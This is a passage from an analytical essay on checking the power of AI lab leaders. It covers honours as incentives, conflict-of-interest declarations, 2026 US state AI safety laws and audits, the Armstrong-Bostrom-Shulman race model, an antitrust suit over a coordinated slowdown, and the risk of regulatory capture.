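Conditional authority looks the most promising for safety, because it acts directly on the dangerous decision and a lab can try it without replacing anyone. Temporary and exchangeable authority work better together than alone. With a year left in her term, the leader in the example would lose only $2 billion worth of control if dismissed. If dismissal also meant losing the new role, which she values at $12 billion, a 20% chance of it would have an expected cost of $2.8 billion, and she would obey the rule again.

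## Status, disclosure, inspection and rules shared by rivals

A board has to agree before a lab can put its chief executive on a fixed term or pass her decisions to a committee, but people outside the lab can affect her influence without that agreement. They can praise her or stop praising her, ask what she has at stake, inspect the lab, and make rules that bind its rivals too.

### Honours as pay

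Titles and medals cost an organisation almost nothing, yet people work hard for them. *Status incentives* (Besley and Ghatak, 2008) models an employer that can reward good work with money, an honour, or both. The honour loses value as more people receive it. Suppose it is worth 10 points minus 2 points for every 10% of staff who have it. It is then worth 8 points to each recipient if one employee in ten has it, and nothing if half the staff do.

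Honours have an advantage over bonuses when good work is hard to prove. An employer who knows that an employee did well can still deny it to save the cost of a bonus if no court could confirm the truth. Employees therefore have reason to distrust a promised bonus, but less reason to distrust a promised medal, since withholding one saves nothing. Besley and Ghatak found that organisations gain most from honours when success is valuable and difficult to verify, which fairly describes safety work at an AI lab.

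An employer who can create honours for free can also sell so many that nobody values them. A safety prize would have the same problem if its judges relied on the labs for funding.

In *Status and incentives*, Auriol and Renault (2008) treat status as something one person can gain only if another loses some. If that is right, a public ranking of labs by safety could not raise every leader's status, but it would give leaders who care about rank a reason to compete on safety too.

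### Stars in Lusaka

*No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) directly compared honours with money in a field experiment in Zambia. A public health organisation trained hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms, as protection against HIV, and the researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to four schemes. Stylists in the first group sold as volunteers, those in the second kept 10% of the price, and those in the third kept 90%. Each stylist in the fourth group got a thermometer poster to display in the salon, and the organisation stamped a star on it for every pack sold.

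The volunteers sold about 7 packs each over the year, beyond the 12 that everyone had to buy at the start. Stylists who earned stars sold about 7.5 more packs than the volunteers. Neither commission changed sales significantly.

Some salons in the other groups received a thermometer that looked the same but showed average sales in the area. Their sales did not rise, so the poster did not work as an advertisement. The effect of the stars grew by about one pack for each additional salon taking part nearby, so stylists probably cared what their peers could see. Stylists who had given more to an HIV charity also seemed to respond more strongly to the stars.

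The experiment is much weaker evidence that honours motivate people better than money in general. A pack cost about 10 US cents, so a stylist on the higher commission who sold nine packs would have earned about 80 cents in a year. The poorest stylists seemed to sell more when they earned a commission, and Ashraf and colleagues expected that a large enough payment would work better than the stars. But a lab leader with $20 billion in shares is in a similar position to the better-off stylists, because almost any bonus is small relative to her wealth.

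Honours can also matter when more money is at stake. Ashraf and colleagues cite research by Ian Larkin on a software company whose employees seemed willing to give up about $27,000 of revenue for a gold star and company-wide recognition. The leader in the main example gains $2.5 billion by ignoring a pause, about 100,000 times as much. A prize is unlikely to offset that gain, but it might persuade her to publish a safety method or lend researchers to an outside evaluator, since she would gain little by refusing.

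### Whose praise, and for what?

The stylists had an obvious audience in the salons next door, but lab leaders have several audiences, which admire different things. Many of their own researchers want caution. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, describes a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which individual lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. A leader has a practical reason to want these employees' respect, since they could leave. The White House has been less receptive to slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and competition from China.

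Even an audience that values safety may reward statements about safety rather than safer conduct. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. The endorsements made news the same day, but it will take months or years to learn whether the labs slow down. Warnings may also help to sell a product. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its models by describing how dangerous they are.

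Suppose a leader promises to test every model for longer. The promise earns her standing that she values at $300 million, and keeping it would cost her $200 million. If she would lose all that standing when a breach came to light, she keeps the promise only if

chance that a breach comes to light × $300 million > $200 million,

so the chance must exceed two-thirds. That is about twice the share of frauds at large listed companies that anyone detects, by the estimate mentioned earlier.

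Praise would work better if it came after a lab had acted. In the study by Ashraf and colleagues, stylists earned a star after selling condoms, not for promising to sell them. A safety prize could similarly honour what a lab did two years ago, once outsiders had checked it. Judges would still have to choose something they could count. Ashraf and colleagues rewarded sales because nobody could measure how many people used the condoms. If a prize rewarded the number of tests a lab ran, the lab might run many easy ones.

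### Should a leader declare interests that are not money?

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether the wish for fame or a strong belief counts as a conflict of interest. In a smoker's 2005 Scottish case against Imperial Tobacco, the judge thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to argue against treating every belief as a conflict. They warn that doing so makes conflicts look unavoidable, and institutions then stop trying to deal with the financial ones, for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

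They offer three tests for a conflict of interest: the person could in theory get rid of it, it pushes judgement in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread far beyond one individual. A researcher's shares in a drug company pass the first test because the researcher could sell them, and they pass the other two as well. A wish for fame fails the second test, because a scientist can become famous on either side of a question.

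Others define conflicts of interest more broadly. *Understanding “interests”* traces the idea of an interest back through Adam Smith, Max Weber and Jeremy Bentham, who counted power among the interests that drive people, and concludes that definitions should include non-financial interests. *Beyond Money*, which is about doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, points out that such a doctor may gain standing among colleagues who share the same beliefs. It suggests that this can influence a doctor more than money does.

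A lab leader's interest in rank comes closer to meeting Bero and Grundy's tests for a conflict of interest than a scientist's interest in fame does. Its effect is predictable, because it nearly always discourages her from pausing when rivals do not, and her decisions affect millions of people. It fails only the test of whether she could get rid of it, since she cannot sell her rank as she could sell shares. Bero and Grundy do not count an interest as a conflict if stepping aside is the only remedy, but that seems a poor reason to ignore it in someone with so much power. They also say that conflicts arising from personal relationships may do more damage when the person is in charge.

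Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had excluded some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug. A lab that barred people with strong views about AI risk from its safety committee could easily end up with a committee that favoured release. Bero and Grundy would instead ask candidates to describe their backgrounds and views, and then choose a panel with opposing views.

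### What a declaration could contain

A form that asked a leader whether she enjoyed power would be useless. It should ask for facts that somebody else could check. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, already does something like this. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, its categories include public statements of a clear opinion on the matter under review, and offices held in organisations with a direct interest in it. A lab leader could declare four things:

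| Declaration | Example | Decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Political roles | An office she holds, or has discussed running for | A release or announcement timed to please voters or officials |
| Rivalries | A lawsuit against another lab's leader, or a bitter departure from that lab | A pause that would let that lab go ahead |
| Public predictions | A date by which she has said her lab will reach some milestone | A delay that would prove her wrong |
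| Control over successors and overseers | Votes, vetoes, or a relative on the committee that chooses directors | Any judgement about her own conduct |

In 2017, for example, Altman could have declared that he was thinking about running for governor. That would have been respectable, and his puzzled co-founders could have discussed it with him openly.

Declaring a conflict of interest should have some consequence. Bero and Grundy worry that disclosing a conflict can seem to excuse people from doing anything about it. A chief executive cannot step aside from every release without giving up much of her job, but she can stay out of narrower decisions, such as who tests the model or whether the lab has met its own safety threshold. For example, if she has publicly promised a model by June, someone else should decide whether it has passed its safety tests.

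### Inspection by law

Outsiders also need a way to learn what a leader would not declare. California's SB 53 has applied to AI developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the new element in the Illinois law, since the earlier laws rely mainly on developers' own reports.

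| Duty | States | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three | Standing, if the lab departs from it |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three | Standing |
| Protect staff who report dangers | California, Illinois | Authority, because the leader has less control over what staff disclose |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Standing, and a little authority, because an outsider can look inside |
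| Pay fines for violations | All three | Money, though very little |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires developers to send its emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A leader could otherwise keep such a model secret for months. None of the duties in the table gives anyone the power to stop a release.

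The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue and value. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the smallest of these would take in $1 million in about 18 hours. A $3 million fine is 0.0003% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and a leader with 1% of the shares would bear $30,000 of it. She gains $2.5 billion by ignoring a pause in the main example, so the state would have to fine the company $250 billion to cancel her gain, even if it were certain to catch her.

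So the laws have to work mainly through standing and the board, and an audit could help a lot with this. Suppose that without an audit, the board has only a 25% chance of discovering that the leader in the example ignored a pause. If the board then has a 40% chance of dismissing her, and she values control at $20 billion, her expected loss is $2 billion, so she ignores the pause. If an audit raises the chance of discovery to 50%, her expected loss is $4 billion and she obeys.

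A yearly audit may come too late to have that effect. By the time the auditor reports, the model may have been on sale for ten months and made the company a lot of money. If that success makes the board half as likely to dismiss her, her expected loss falls back to $2 billion.

The leader may also influence what the auditor checks. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarises the Illinois duty as an audit of whether the developer complies with its own framework. A lab that loosened its framework before a release could therefore pass. The developer also hires the auditor, which may not have a financial interest in the developer but might still want its business next year. The state could fix this by assigning auditors itself.

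Evaluators who work inside the lab would see problems sooner than an auditor who visits once a year, and could warn the board before it decides on a release. Amodei's September proposal would give them offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. But a leader could also befriend these evaluators more easily than a visiting auditor, so the lab should not choose them.

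### Why labs race

Inspection does nothing about a leader's fear that a less careful rival will overtake her. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that fear. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

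A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it sεe/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the two effects are equal, which gives

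s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or full safety if this is more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A leader who cares about rank has high enmity, and so does one who fears what a rival would do with a working AI. OpenAI's founders, for example, feared that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. In the model, both motives have the same effect, and leaders with either one take fewer safety precautions.

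When everyone knows every team's ability, the ablest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next one:

s = lead ÷ e.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leading team's safety level would fall to 0.1. This matches the earlier prediction that safety thresholds loosen as a lab's lead shrinks, although agreement between two models cannot confirm what real leaders do.

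The last two columns also show why inspectors should publish how carefully a lab tests its models but keep rivals from learning how capable its unreleased models are.

### A rule for every lab

Suppose a rule makes both teams choose full safety. Each gives up the same amount of speed, so the abler team still wins, and neither loses rank by obeying. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each has an even chance of winning with or without the rule. The rule prevents the disasters that would otherwise follow half the wins, which raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5.

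But each team would do even better if its rival obeyed the rule and it did not. A team that secretly cut its safety from 1 to about 0.82 would raise its chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds, and its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. Under a shared rule, then, a team doesn't lose rank by obeying, but it can still gain by cheating, so rivals must be able to check on each other or trust someone else to do it.

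Some shared rules would be harder to establish than others. ABC News describes several levels of international agreement that Amodei proposed. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, but a lab can improve a model in the same data centre that serves its customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

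Foreign labs may refuse to join. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a pause should bind frontier labs in several countries and be verified.

The race model gives some support to the first half of that argument and less to the second. Suppose one of the two teams publicly binds itself to full safety and the other remains free to choose. The free team chooses a safety of 0.82, just as the cheat did. The bound team's chance of winning falls from one-half to one-third, which a leader who cares about rank would hate. Yet the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, because the free team has less need to sacrifice safety to win. This result assumes that the free team believes the promise and fears a disaster just as much as the bound team does, so it would not hold for a foreign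 lab that thought the danger was imaginary.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, six days after the four leaders endorsed a slowdown, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces what customers get for their subscriptions.

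Their evidence, as reported, is mostly public. Amodei published an essay and the others agreed with it the same day. The companies may well answer that praising the same idea does not amount to making a contract. A detailed private agreement on when to pause would be safer for the public than a few friendly posts, but easier to attack in court.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

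The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. A law that set the pace for every lab would avoid most of the legal risk, and any lab can slow down on its own. So a leader who blames antitrust law for her lab's speed should at least be lobbying for such a law.

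### Rules that keep newcomers out

A leader may lobby for a shared rule because it protects her position. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on compliance, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a lab with $500 million would spend 4%. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, but the newest companies in a thriving industry can still struggle.

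The suspicion is reasonable because leading labs help write the rules. Amodei released one of his 2026 essays with an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing frontier models, and said the company intended to provide substantial financial backing. But Anthropic knows more about such testing than most legislators, so it would be odd to exclude it from the process.

There is also a case for having fewer labs. In the race model, going from five teams to two at an enmity of 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% when nobody knows any team's ability, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But the leaders of the two remaining labs would have far more influence than any of the five leaders had before, and the model doesn't count that as a harm.

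The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This protects newcomers, but it would also exempt a small lab that built a dangerous model before it had many customers. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better, provided that small labs could get help paying for testing.

A leader's motives are easier to judge from the details of the rule she supports than from her support for regulation in general. An established lab could easily afford an expensive licence, which might keep out its next competitor. A speed limit on self-improving AI would hold back the most advanced labs first. A leader who backed the speed limit, and let people outside the industry set it, would be limiting her own discretion as well as everyone else's.
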